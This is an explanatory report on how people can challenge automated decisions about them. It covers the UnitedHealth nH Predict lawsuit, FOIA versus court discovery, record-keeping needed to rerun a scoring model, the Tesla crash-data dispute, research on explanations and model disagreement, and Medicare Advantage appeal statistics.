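FOIA would have been little use to the family of Gene Lokken because his insurer was a private company. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, which insured him through a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 against UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, and its subsidiary naviHealth.

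The suit concerns nH Predict, naviHealth software that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off care in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has decided who is right.

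Many claims about the tool are allegations. The best known is that it has a 90 percent error rate. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traces this to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People who appeal are probably not typical, so the overturn rate among them is a poor measure of how often the software is wrong.

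Other evidence is firmer. The health news outlet STAT reported on internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Senate investigators found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, though the timing alone does not show that the software caused the increase.

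In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but he let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in their coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs could sue over whether it had done so. The ruling's limits on the case later determined which documents the plaintiffs could get.

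UnitedHealth then proposed to hand over evidence in two stages. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, and UnitedHealth could then have asked for judgment. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the proposal in the court's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). If she had agreed, the plaintiffs might have lost before seeing any evidence about how UnitedHealth treated other patients.

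### The disclosure order of March 2026

The two sides kept arguing about documents, and on 9 March 2026 Elkins gave the plaintiffs at least part of what they wanted in each of seven categories. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce, among other things:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether UnitedHealth designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
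- the names of the people who developed it
- records of how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw it
- pay and performance records for the staff who made recommendations about patients' care
- projected savings on this kind of care
- contact details for the staff who decided to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class

Elkins also let the plaintiffs seek records from as far back as 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so that they could compare its practices before and after.

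UnitedHealth did not have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines on which nH Predict is based, because Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. This follows from how the case had narrowed. If the promise was that doctors would decide, the plaintiffs need to show who decided, and using even a perfectly accurate program could have broken that promise. The disclosure is the most extensive yet ordered in the case, but it will not let the plaintiffs run the software or check its predictions themselves.

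Elkins said that whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a question for later in the case, so the order is not a ruling against UnitedHealth. A document only has to be relevant for a court to order its disclosure, and some of these documents may help UnitedHealth.

### After the order

UnitedHealth missed the original deadline of 30 March. Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, reports that the company asked for another 30 days because the records were complex and ran to tens of thousands of documents. The court's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) granted a second extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose, and moved the deadline to 6 May for some categories of records and to 20 May for the staff performance records.

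By summer there was a new dispute, over the bids in which UnitedHealth sets out its prices to CMS. The plaintiffs requested the bids to calculate compensation for what they call a price premium, the extra amount that members paid for a plan because they believed people would review their claims. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), which is one side's account, UnitedHealth objected, and then insisted that the plaintiffs accept a new defence before it would respond. This defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. If it succeeded, it could remove much of the money at stake, however damaging the internal documents were.

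The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), evidence-gathering continues into 2027 and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

### Comparing the two routes

Anyone, including a journalist or a residents' group, can file a FOIA request without showing an injury. That suits systems like power rationing, where individuals struggle to prove that a decision harmed them in particular. But requests can go only to public bodies, and FOIA covers only federal ones. FOIA also lets agencies withhold trade secrets, so software documents that CMS holds may stay private.

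Discovery can reach a private company's emails and pay records, which a FOIA request would not. But someone must have a legal claim and keep the case going long enough to obtain the records. Plaintiffs must also show that documents are relevant before seeing them. When the defendant is a government, a court can sometimes go further than it has with UnitedHealth. EFF's complaint cites cases in which courts ordered American states to disclose and audit algorithms after cuts to people's benefits.

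A FOIA request is cheap if the agency answers it. Otherwise the requester needs a lawyer, and EFF has lawyers on staff. A class action costs far more. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) is 50 pages long and covers one dispute about documents, and the plaintiffs still have to pay for experts. Law firms usually take such cases for a share of any award, so they have little reason to sue over a harmful system if the damages would be small.

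FOIA was also quicker in these cases. EFF had records to publish in a little over seven months, while the Lokken plaintiffs waited nearly 28 months for the March order. Anyone can read what EFF obtained, so a citizens' jury examining WISeR could already use it. Documents produced in discovery go to the opposing lawyers, and many may never become public. In February 2026, the two sides in Lokken asked the court to keep sealing documents attached to UnitedHealth's arguments against disclosure (*Joint Motion to Continue Sealing*, 2026).

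Neither route is fast enough for a patient who needs treatment now. Lokken died before his case began, and if the class wins, its members will get money rather than care. One patient in Washington state told reporters that overturning an incorrect WISeR refusal took more than two months, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. That is a long wait for someone in pain, but EFF waited more than three times as long for its first records. Marian would do better to phone her therapist and ask for the missing notes.

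## Technical obstacles to showing that a decision was wrong

The error in Marian Doyle's case is easy to prove because her therapist has the missing notes and anyone can read them. In many other cases, the evidence exists only on the deployer's computers, if the deployer has kept it at all. Even people with complete records may disagree about what proves that a decision was wrong.

Consider a simpler decision than Marian's. Rosa Keller, an invented 81-year-old, applies to a public programme for care at home. A nurse records how limited her mobility is (m, on a scale from 0 to 5) and how many times she has fallen in the past six months (f). Software combines the two into a score, z, and converts it into a probability, p, that she needs care:

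z = −1.6 + 0.4m + 0.3f

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The programme approves care when p is above 0.5, which happens whenever z is above zero. Rosa's record has m = 2 and f = 1, so z is −0.5, p is 0.38, and the programme refuses her. But the nurse typed the wrong mobility score. With the correct score of 4, z is 0.3 and p is 0.57, so the programme would have approved her care.

### Reconstructing a past decision

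Suppose Rosa appeals seven months later. To find out what happened, someone has to repeat the original calculation exactly, which requires more than the formula.

A rerun must use the same inputs the software used when it refused Rosa. If the nurse has since corrected the file and the system keeps only the latest value, the rerun approves her, and staff might reasonably conclude that the software malfunctioned and look for a fault it doesn't have. The rerun must also use the same version of the model. If the vendor has since updated it, the rerun tests a formula that wasn't used to refuse her.

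The deployer often sets the threshold separately from the model. If the programme had raised the threshold to 0.6 that month because it was short of money, Rosa's correct score of 0.57 would also have led to a refusal. Without a record of the threshold, she cannot show that the typing error made any difference. The deployer may also apply rules outside the model, such as one that refuses anybody whose last assessment is more than a year old, whatever their score.

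Human edits change what there is to dispute. If a supervisor read the nurse's notes and lowered the mobility score from 4 to 2, Rosa has to dispute the supervisor's judgment, and pointing out a slip won't help her. If the system saves only the final score, she can't tell from the record whether the 2 was a judgment or a slip.

Rosa's formula gives the same answer every time, but some newer systems don't. A language model that reads the nurse's notes and fills in the mobility score may pick among likely outputs partly at random, so it could produce a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next, and a 3 gives p = 0.48 and a refusal. To reproduce the original output, investigators would need the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence), the other settings, and sometimes the same hardware. It is much easier for the deployer to save the output.

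The EU's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

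Rosa's system would be on the Annex III list, since it evaluates eligibility for a public service. But the Act does not specify what its log must contain. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where the log must include the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. A provider could log the time and result of Rosa's refusal, but not the threshold, and could still argue that it had complied.

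Six months is also short for a dispute. Rosa could appeal after the deployer had lawfully deleted the log, and some cases, like CK's in Austria, run for years. Medical record laws often require hospitals to keep patients' notes for years, which helps preserve the inputs but not necessarily the model version or the threshold.

### Systems that never stop deciding

The programme refused Rosa once, on the basis of one record, whereas a driverless car's software processes sensor data many times a second, each time updating its estimate of where things are and its planned path. Each estimate depends on earlier ones, because the software tracks objects over time and the car's own movement changes what the cameras record next. A crash may result from dozens of slightly late or uncertain outputs, none of which looks like a mistake by itself.

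To work out what the software computed, investigators need an unbroken stretch of sensor data and the software's internal state at the start of it. To find out whether a different braking threshold would have saved someone, they also need a simulation, because a car that brakes earlier is in a different place a second later and its cameras would have recorded different images. The simulation depends on assumptions about the tyres, the road and other people's reactions, and each side in a lawsuit can dispute them. Engineers investigating a power grid also have to model what would have happened if the software had chosen differently, because disconnecting one district changes the load on the lines that serve the others.

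Infrastructure operators also have security reasons for secrecy, as well as trade secrets to protect. A full record of a decision to ration power might include details an attacker could use, such as which lines were close to overload, which substations supply hospitals, and how the software responds when equipment fails. In the United States, a 2015 law exempts designated "critical electric infrastructure information" from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

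Security is a good reason for a utility to withhold its wiring diagram, but a weaker reason to withhold everything else. The utility could publish its order of priorities and the number of hours each district spent without power, and let a few reviewers inspect the rest in confidence. A resident with an oxygen machine who complains about those priorities could make most of her case from the published information.

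### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida lawsuit involved several of these problems. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo. He later said that he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to retrieve a dropped phone. The car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

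After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packages the relevant data into what the company calls a snapshot. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack it and distribute the files. Staff can find the files by searching for the identifier of the Autopilot computer or of the trip. Tesla can then make an augmented video of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding.

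Angulo and Benavides Leon's family began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs, but its searches for both identifiers returned nothing, so it concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no further log data. It said it could not check the car's own computers because it understood that the Florida Highway Patrol had them.

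In fact, the car had sent the snapshot moments after the crash, and Tesla's system had automatically confirmed receipt. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car then marked its local copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy too. But Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs theorized that someone had tried to delete a properly indexed package, which might explain how the index entries could be missing while the data survived.

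The copy in the car was also at risk. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's two computers to a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged at a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from the screen's computer and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that contradicted it. An engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that switching the computer on starts automatic processes, possibly including software updates, which could have destroyed the snapshot.

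The plaintiffs got both computers back from the police in August 2024. Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot unit to see what was on it, but a hacker helping the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, strongly objected. After long negotiations, he worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate that leaves the original untouched. Within minutes he found the snapshot and the confirmation that Tesla had received it, more than five years after the crash.

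The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against it as a penalty, or at least to treat the alleged defect as established. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Bloom granted the motion only in part. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

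Even then, the two sides disagreed about what the record proved. The reconstructed video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the system should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. Both could be right, and consistent with that, the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable in August 2025. It ordered the company to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

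The plaintiffs did not need to identify one wrong output. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the features the plaintiffs said a safe car would have had: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more needless stops. A snapshot can show what a car detected, but even perfect data would not settle whether Tesla should have designed the car differently.

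Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

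Other families may find it hard to repeat what the plaintiffs did. The plaintiffs depended on the police keeping two damaged computers for five years and on a hacker who had spent years taking such computers apart. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract the data if the same accident happened today.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

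A complete record would let Rosa prove what the software did, but she would still have to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways it could be wrong.

Let y be the fact the decision should depend on. In Rosa's case, y = 1 if she needs care and y = 0 if she doesn't. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y. But nobody can observe y directly when deciding, so the programme measures some features, x, and chooses a threshold, τ. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x), the true probability of need among people with those features, is above τ.

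The programme's actual decision can differ from this because it uses a model's estimate, p̂, in place of the unknown probability p(x), and a recorded version of the features, x̃, which may differ from x. The programme approves if p̂(x̃) is above τ. Rosa's refusal can be epistemically wrong because of a bad model or a bad record. It can also be epistemically correct and normatively wrong. For example, if 45 out of 100 people with her true features need care, a threshold of 0.5 means refusing all 100, including the 45 who need it.

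These definitions hold a deployer to its own goal and threshold. This helps in a negotiation, because the deployer cannot reject the standard without rejecting its own policy. Someone who thinks the policy itself is unfair needs a different argument.

The definitions also suit some decisions better than others. Loan repayment can eventually be observed, but whether an injection is medically necessary is partly a judgment about how to apply coverage rules. When organs or electricity are scarce, not everyone who needs them can get them, so there is no correct answer for one person considered alone. A patient contesting their place on a transplant list would have to argue that someone else should have ranked lower.

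### Why standard explanations prove so little

Computer scientists have developed several ways to explain a model's output without examining its internal workings. Freiesleben and colleagues test three of them by asking what a person can conclude when an explanation conflicts with common sense.

One example uses data on 1,000 German loans. A model trained on the data refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. That comparison is a counterfactual explanation, and it looks absurd. Another method, LIME, estimates which way each feature pushes the result by fitting a simple straight-line model to the outputs around one case. It also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

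When a counterfactual explanation shows that the model refused one person but would approve a very similar one, the error may lie in the approval. Suppose, in a slight adaptation of a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues, that one person's true probability of repaying is 0.2 and a very similar person's is 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender should refuse both. If the model wrongly approves the person at 0.26, a counterfactual explanation will expose that mistake to the person at 0.2, whose own refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model wrongly decides some case within a small distance of the person's own.

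LIME provides even less evidence that a decision was wrong. A feature can push the estimated probability in the wrong direction without moving anyone with similar data across the decision threshold, so LIME may reveal inaccurate probabilities where every decision is still right.

Their remaining method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. In the loan data, a simpler model refused everyone with a loan of more than 31.5 months and a current account in certain categories. A lender might believe that good savings are a sufficient reason to approve a long loan. Ten borrowers in the training data met the conditions for refusal but also had good savings, so if the lender's belief is right, the model decides some such cases wrongly. An applicant still cannot tell from this whether the model decided her own case wrongly.

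The argument is sound, but it slightly understates what counterfactuals can show. If two nearly identical people deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the decisions is wrong. That is much more informative than learning that the model errs somewhere. But it is hard to show that they deserve the same decision, because any threshold separates some people who are almost alike, even when the model is perfect. Different results for two similar people are therefore not in themselves a sign of error.

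The loan model that produced the absurd counterfactual was also less accurate than simply approving everyone. It was right 68 percent of the time on test data in which 70 percent of applicants were good risks. An applicant who learned this could object to the lender using the model at all, which is a stronger complaint than saying its explanation was odd.

These methods would mostly fail to help Rosa find the error. The software could correctly report that she would have been approved with a mobility score of 4, with three falls, or with a mobility score of 3 and two falls. If it selects the smallest change by straight-line distance, it will report the last of these. Only an explanation that mentions mobility is likely to make her ask what score is on file. LIME would show that worse mobility and more falls both raise her chances of approval, as they should. The error is in her record rather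 than the model, so explaining the model doesn't reveal it. Huang and Grote make the same point about a mortgage applicant whose debts are wrongly recorded, and recommend checking the record with her.

In a crowdsourced study, Yurrita Semperena (2025), *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found that explanations and appeal mechanisms both improved people's perceptions of fairness. So a deployer could make people feel more fairly treated by giving them explanations that are of little use in an appeal.

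### Wrong inputs and neglected facts

Rosa's wrong mobility score is the simplest of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think should reverse a decision. If she proves her true score, and the model gives a different decision with it, the refusal was epistemically wrong. Their proof assumes that the model is correct, which the deployer is in no position to dispute, since it relied on the model to refuse her.

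Correcting an error shows that the decision was wrong only if the correction changes the result. If Rosa's true mobility score had been 3, p would have been 0.48 and the refusal would have stood. To check this, she needs a rerun with the original model and threshold, so even this simple challenge can fail because of the missing records described earlier.

Rosa might also have evidence that was never entered into the software. Suppose her husband, who lifts her in and out of bed every day, has just gone into hospital. The form has no field for this, so the estimate can be accurate for people with her mobility and history of falls but wrong for her once the reviewer knows about her husband. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They start from the principle that a belief should be based on all the available evidence, and they prove that using additional features never increases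 the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided that the probabilities are right.

The proof holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a stricter programme approves care only when the probability that someone needs it is above 0.8, and 200 applicants each seem to have a probability of 0.85. It approves them all, and 30 of them don't need care. New information then divides them into 100 people with a probability of 0.95 and 100 with a probability of 0.75. The programme now approves the first group, of whom 5 don't need care, and refuses the second, of whom 75 do, so wrong decisions rise from 30 to 80.

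The principle still holds, though, if errors are weighted by the programme's own standards. A programme that requires 0.8 in effect treats a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With that weighting, the extra information reduces the harm from 120 to 95. A lay panel could reasonably consider whether the weighting is defensible in home care.

In practice, no model will include the husband's hospital stay, so a person has to judge how much it matters, and Rosa has to persuade them. Freiesleben and colleagues think deployers should be most willing to listen when their model performs poorly or is uncertain about the individual.

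### When equally good models disagree

The remaining kind of evidence, disagreement among equally good models, is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the vendor's engineers had also built this formula from the same data, and that it is just as accurate overall:

z = −1.1 + 0.2m + 0.8f

This model gives more weight to falls and less to mobility. On Rosa's original record, with the typing error still in it, z is 0.1 and p is 0.52, so the model would have approved her.

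Disagreements like this arise because building a model involves many choices. Engineers make some for good reasons, others by convention, and a few, such as the random seed used in training, arbitrarily. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the resulting models are equally well supported, so are their predictions about an individual. They want deployers to tell people how much these models disagree about their case.

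They also give a formula for measuring it. In a random sample of 100 equally good models, for example, 70 might refuse Rosa and 30 might approve her. Then 30 models are wrong about her if refusal is correct, and 70 are wrong if approval is correct. Either way, a model picked at random has at least about a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

The 30 percent figure is how often models built this way err about Rosa, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. It would be the same even if her refusal were certainly correct. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that a decision was right. If the training records understated the needs of people who live alone, all 100 models might wrongly refuse such a person, and the formula would give zero.

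The comparison must also be fair. Rosa's rival formula is a single example, and someone who tries enough formulas can probably find a respectable one that approves almost any borderline applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random, without reference to the person's own data. They accept that building many models to a proper standard is a significant burden for deployers, but reply that a deployer who cannot support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

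Multiplicity seems to be weaker evidence than the other two kinds. If equally good models give different answers about Rosa, the data do not settle her case, and the programme should not defend its refusal just by pointing to its software. But that doesn't mean it should approve her. Someone has to look at other evidence, which in Rosa's case would soon reveal that her mobility score is wrong. With the correct score, the two formulas agree, giving 0.57 and 0.62.

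### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from using one piece of evidence for two purposes. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues mainly ask what should overturn the decision. A letter from Rosa's doctor describing her difficulty in walking should be enough for a review, and so should an even split among equally good models. To get the decision reversed, she would need the nurse's original notes and a rerun.

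Huang and Grote find one situation in which a counterfactual explanation can be powerful by itself. If an applicant would have got a job interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she has good grounds to demand that the employer withdraw its decision. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately set discrimination aside. But finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both might get her an interview. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics to check.

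Their medical example is less convincing. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. Yaojun argues that this pattern does not apply to him because he has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that can leave patients with too much iron. His argument relies on his diagnosis, which Freiesleben and colleagues would call overruling evidence. The counterfactual only helps him see that the diagnosis might be worth mentioning. He has grounds for a review, but thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so a doctor might agree that the model's reason was wrong and still keep the prediction.

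Both papers also mostly consider decisions that software makes alone. If a nurse had refused Rosa partly for reasons of her own, those reasons could still support the refusal even if the score were proved wrong.

To help people find useful evidence, Huang and Grote propose letting them ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the system. The help may matter more than the questions, since Rosa may not know which parts of her life are relevant. In interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita Semperena found that people's ability to contest decisions depended on their dealings with officials and third parties.

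The limit on questions is partly meant to protect privacy, since repeated queries can expose sensitive information or let someone reconstruct the model. Reconstructing a simple model takes very few queries. Rosa's formula contains only three numbers, so three well-chosen queries that return p would reveal them all. An applicant who knew them could see that reporting three falls is enough for approval at Rosa's recorded mobility. A deployer could reveal less by returning only "approve" or "refuse", but that would make it harder for an honest applicant to see how close she was to approval.

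### What a lay panel would need to see

A panel reviewing Rosa's refusal could look for several different faults, and no single document would reveal them all.

| Possible fault | What the panel would need |
|---|---|
| Wrong mobility score | The record as it stood on the day, the nurse's notes, and a rerun with the correct score |
| Neglected fact about Rosa's life | A list of everything the software takes into account, and Rosa's own account with supporting documents |
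| Result that depends on an arbitrary choice of model | The decisions that a random sample of equally accurate models would give on her record, and evidence of their accuracy |
| Unrecorded threshold or separate rule | The settings and rules in force on the day, with the dates of any changes |
| Unjustified change by staff | The original entry, the edited one, who changed it, and why |
| Model that is unreliable for people like Rosa | Error rates for comparable applicants, including those whom the programme refused |

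Most of this needs no mathematics. Anyone on the panel could compare the nurse's notes with the record, or notice that the form has no question about who helps an applicant at home. Members could also understand the finding that 30 out of 100 models would have approved Rosa, but they would need a technician, preferably one who doesn't work for the vendor, to build the sample of models. They could not do any of it for the Medicare trial, where the companies' models are still undisclosed.

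Error rates can be difficult to measure even for a programme that wants to cooperate. Its staff visit the applicants it approves and soon learn whether they needed care, but may never find out whether those it refused did. A programme that counts only the people it approved can therefore discover its wrongful approvals but not its wrongful refusals, and its claim that two models are equally accurate may rest on the same incomplete data. The panel should ask whether anyone has followed up a sample of the people the programme refused.

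## Individual appeals and review by a human

Patients whose insurers refuse a treatment rarely see a model's threshold or error rates, but most insured Americans can ask for a second decision from someone who did not make the first. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the refusals that patients appeal. Few patients appeal, so it is hard to tell how many of the original refusals were wrong.

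### The steps of a Medicare Advantage appeal

Under traditional Medicare, Marian Doyle can appeal only after she has had her injection and a claim exists. If she belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, she could appeal as soon as the plan refused her doctor's request.

A plan has seven days to decide an ordinary request, half the time it had in 2025, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. CMS's *Notices and Forms* sets out the standard form that plans use for a written refusal. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the notice to give specific reasons for the refusal in language patients can understand.

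Before appealing, Marian could ask for her claim file, the material the insurer used to decide. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*, a free tool that drafts the request, explains that the file can include case notes, internal correspondence and phone recordings. Some patients won after obtaining recordings in which company staff introduced errors into their cases. The insurer should supply the file within 30 days, and Marian has 65 days to appeal, so she has time to read it first unless her case is urgent.

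The table covers care that a patient has not yet received. Its later deadlines come from Medicare's guide for patients, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, and CMS's flow chart for 2026, *Medicare Managed Care (Part C – Medicare Advantage)*.

| Step | Who decides | What the patient must do | Time allowed for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | The plan | Nothing, if the doctor makes the request | 7 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
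| Reconsideration | The plan again | Appeal within 65 days | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Independent review | A company under contract to Medicare | Nothing, because the plan must forward the case | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge | Ask within 60 days, with at least $200 at stake | No statutory limit |
| Appeals Council | The Medicare Appeals Council | Ask within 60 days | No statutory limit |
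| Court | A federal district judge | Sue within 60 days, with at least $1,960 at stake | Depends on the court |

The plan cannot let the person who refused the request also reconsider it. If the dispute is about medical necessity, a physician with suitable expertise must decide it, according to the federal regulation as published by Chan Robles, an online law library. If the plan misses the deadline in an urgent case, it has in effect refused again and must send the file to the independent reviewer within 24 hours.

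That reviewer works for Medicare, not the plan. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit care providers, reported that C2C Innovative Solutions would replace Maximus as the reviewer on 1 May 2026. Some providers had complained that Maximus frequently sided with the plans, though LeadingAge did not know whether the complaints influenced CMS.

The hearing, usually held by phone or video, would be Marian's first chance to speak to the person deciding her case. That person is an administrative law judge, who is a lawyer and therefore a lay reviewer in medical matters. Few patients' cases are likely to get that far, because a plan and an independent reviewer must both refuse them first.

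An ordinary case can take 67 days to go through the first decision, the reconsideration and the independent review even if everyone meets the deadlines, not counting extensions or the time Marian spends preparing. An urgent case takes at most nine days before extensions. The plan can reject a patient's own request for the faster process, but CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan* confirms that it must agree if a physician asks. A doctor may therefore help a patient in pain most by making that request.

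### Private insurance for people under 65

Private plans follow a similar sequence with fewer steps. The insurer has 15 days to decide an ordinary request and, according to the COPD Foundation's *What if I am Denied Coverage?*, another 30 days to decide an internal appeal about care the patient hasn't received. The patient can then go to an external reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. According to the HealthCare.gov guide *External Review*, the patient has four months to request this review, the reviewer has 45 days to decide (72 hours in urgent cases), and the fee cannot exceed $25.

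Unlike a Medicare Advantage patient, a privately insured patient has to request this outside review, and can do so only if the insurer made a medical judgment, called the treatment experimental, or cancelled the policy over allegedly false information. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026 by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, cites a study in which only 5 percent of denials were for lack of medical necessity. If software rejects a claim because a referral is missing or a code looks wrong, the patient may be able to appeal only to the insurer.

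### How often appeals succeed

The best national figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, where insurers must report them to CMS. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials (about 470,000), and 80.7 percent of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least in part.

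In August 2026 KFF published figures for 2025, drawn from the statistics that insurers now have to post on their websites. The overturn rate in Medicare Advantage was 67 percent. It was 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, the privately run part of the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the individual plans sold through the federal marketplace.

The 2024 and 2025 figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that Medicare Advantage insurers became much less willing to reverse their decisions. The 2024 figure covers all the insurers and includes urgent requests, while the 2025 figure covers only six large companies, with 69 percent of enrolment, and excludes urgent requests. Insurers may also have counted results differently, because CMS seems not to have told them to combine the results from every level of appeal until early 2026.

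The averages are also calculated differently. Insurers had to post percentages but not the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted each company's rate by its membership. If one insurer overturned 90 of 100 appeals and another of equal size overturned 4 of 10, their combined rate would be 94 of 110, or 85 percent, but weighting by membership would give 65 percent. Kaiser Permanente may have lowered KFF's average in this way. It overturned only 40 percent of appealed denials in 2025, and in 2024 its members appealed just 1.6 percent of denials, far below the average. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the number of appeals.

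### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate of 80.7 percent does not mean that insurers got four out of five denials wrong, because 88.5 percent of the denials never reached an appeal. Let u be the share of those unappealed denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal exposed a wrong denial and every failed appeal concerned a correct one, the share of all denials that were wrong is

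w = (0.115 × 0.807) + (0.885 × u)

The first part comes to 0.093, so insurers got 9.3 percent of their denials wrong if every unappealed denial was correct (u = 0), and about 98 percent wrong if every one was mistaken (u = 1). The appeal statistics are compatible with any error rate in between.

Even these limits depend on what counts as a wrong denial. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse itself because the original request lacked documents. Marian's denial was wrong on the facts, but a careful doctor with only her incomplete file might have denied her request too. Judging insurers by the file they had would put the lower limit below 9.3 percent. Some denials upheld on appeal were presumably wrong too.

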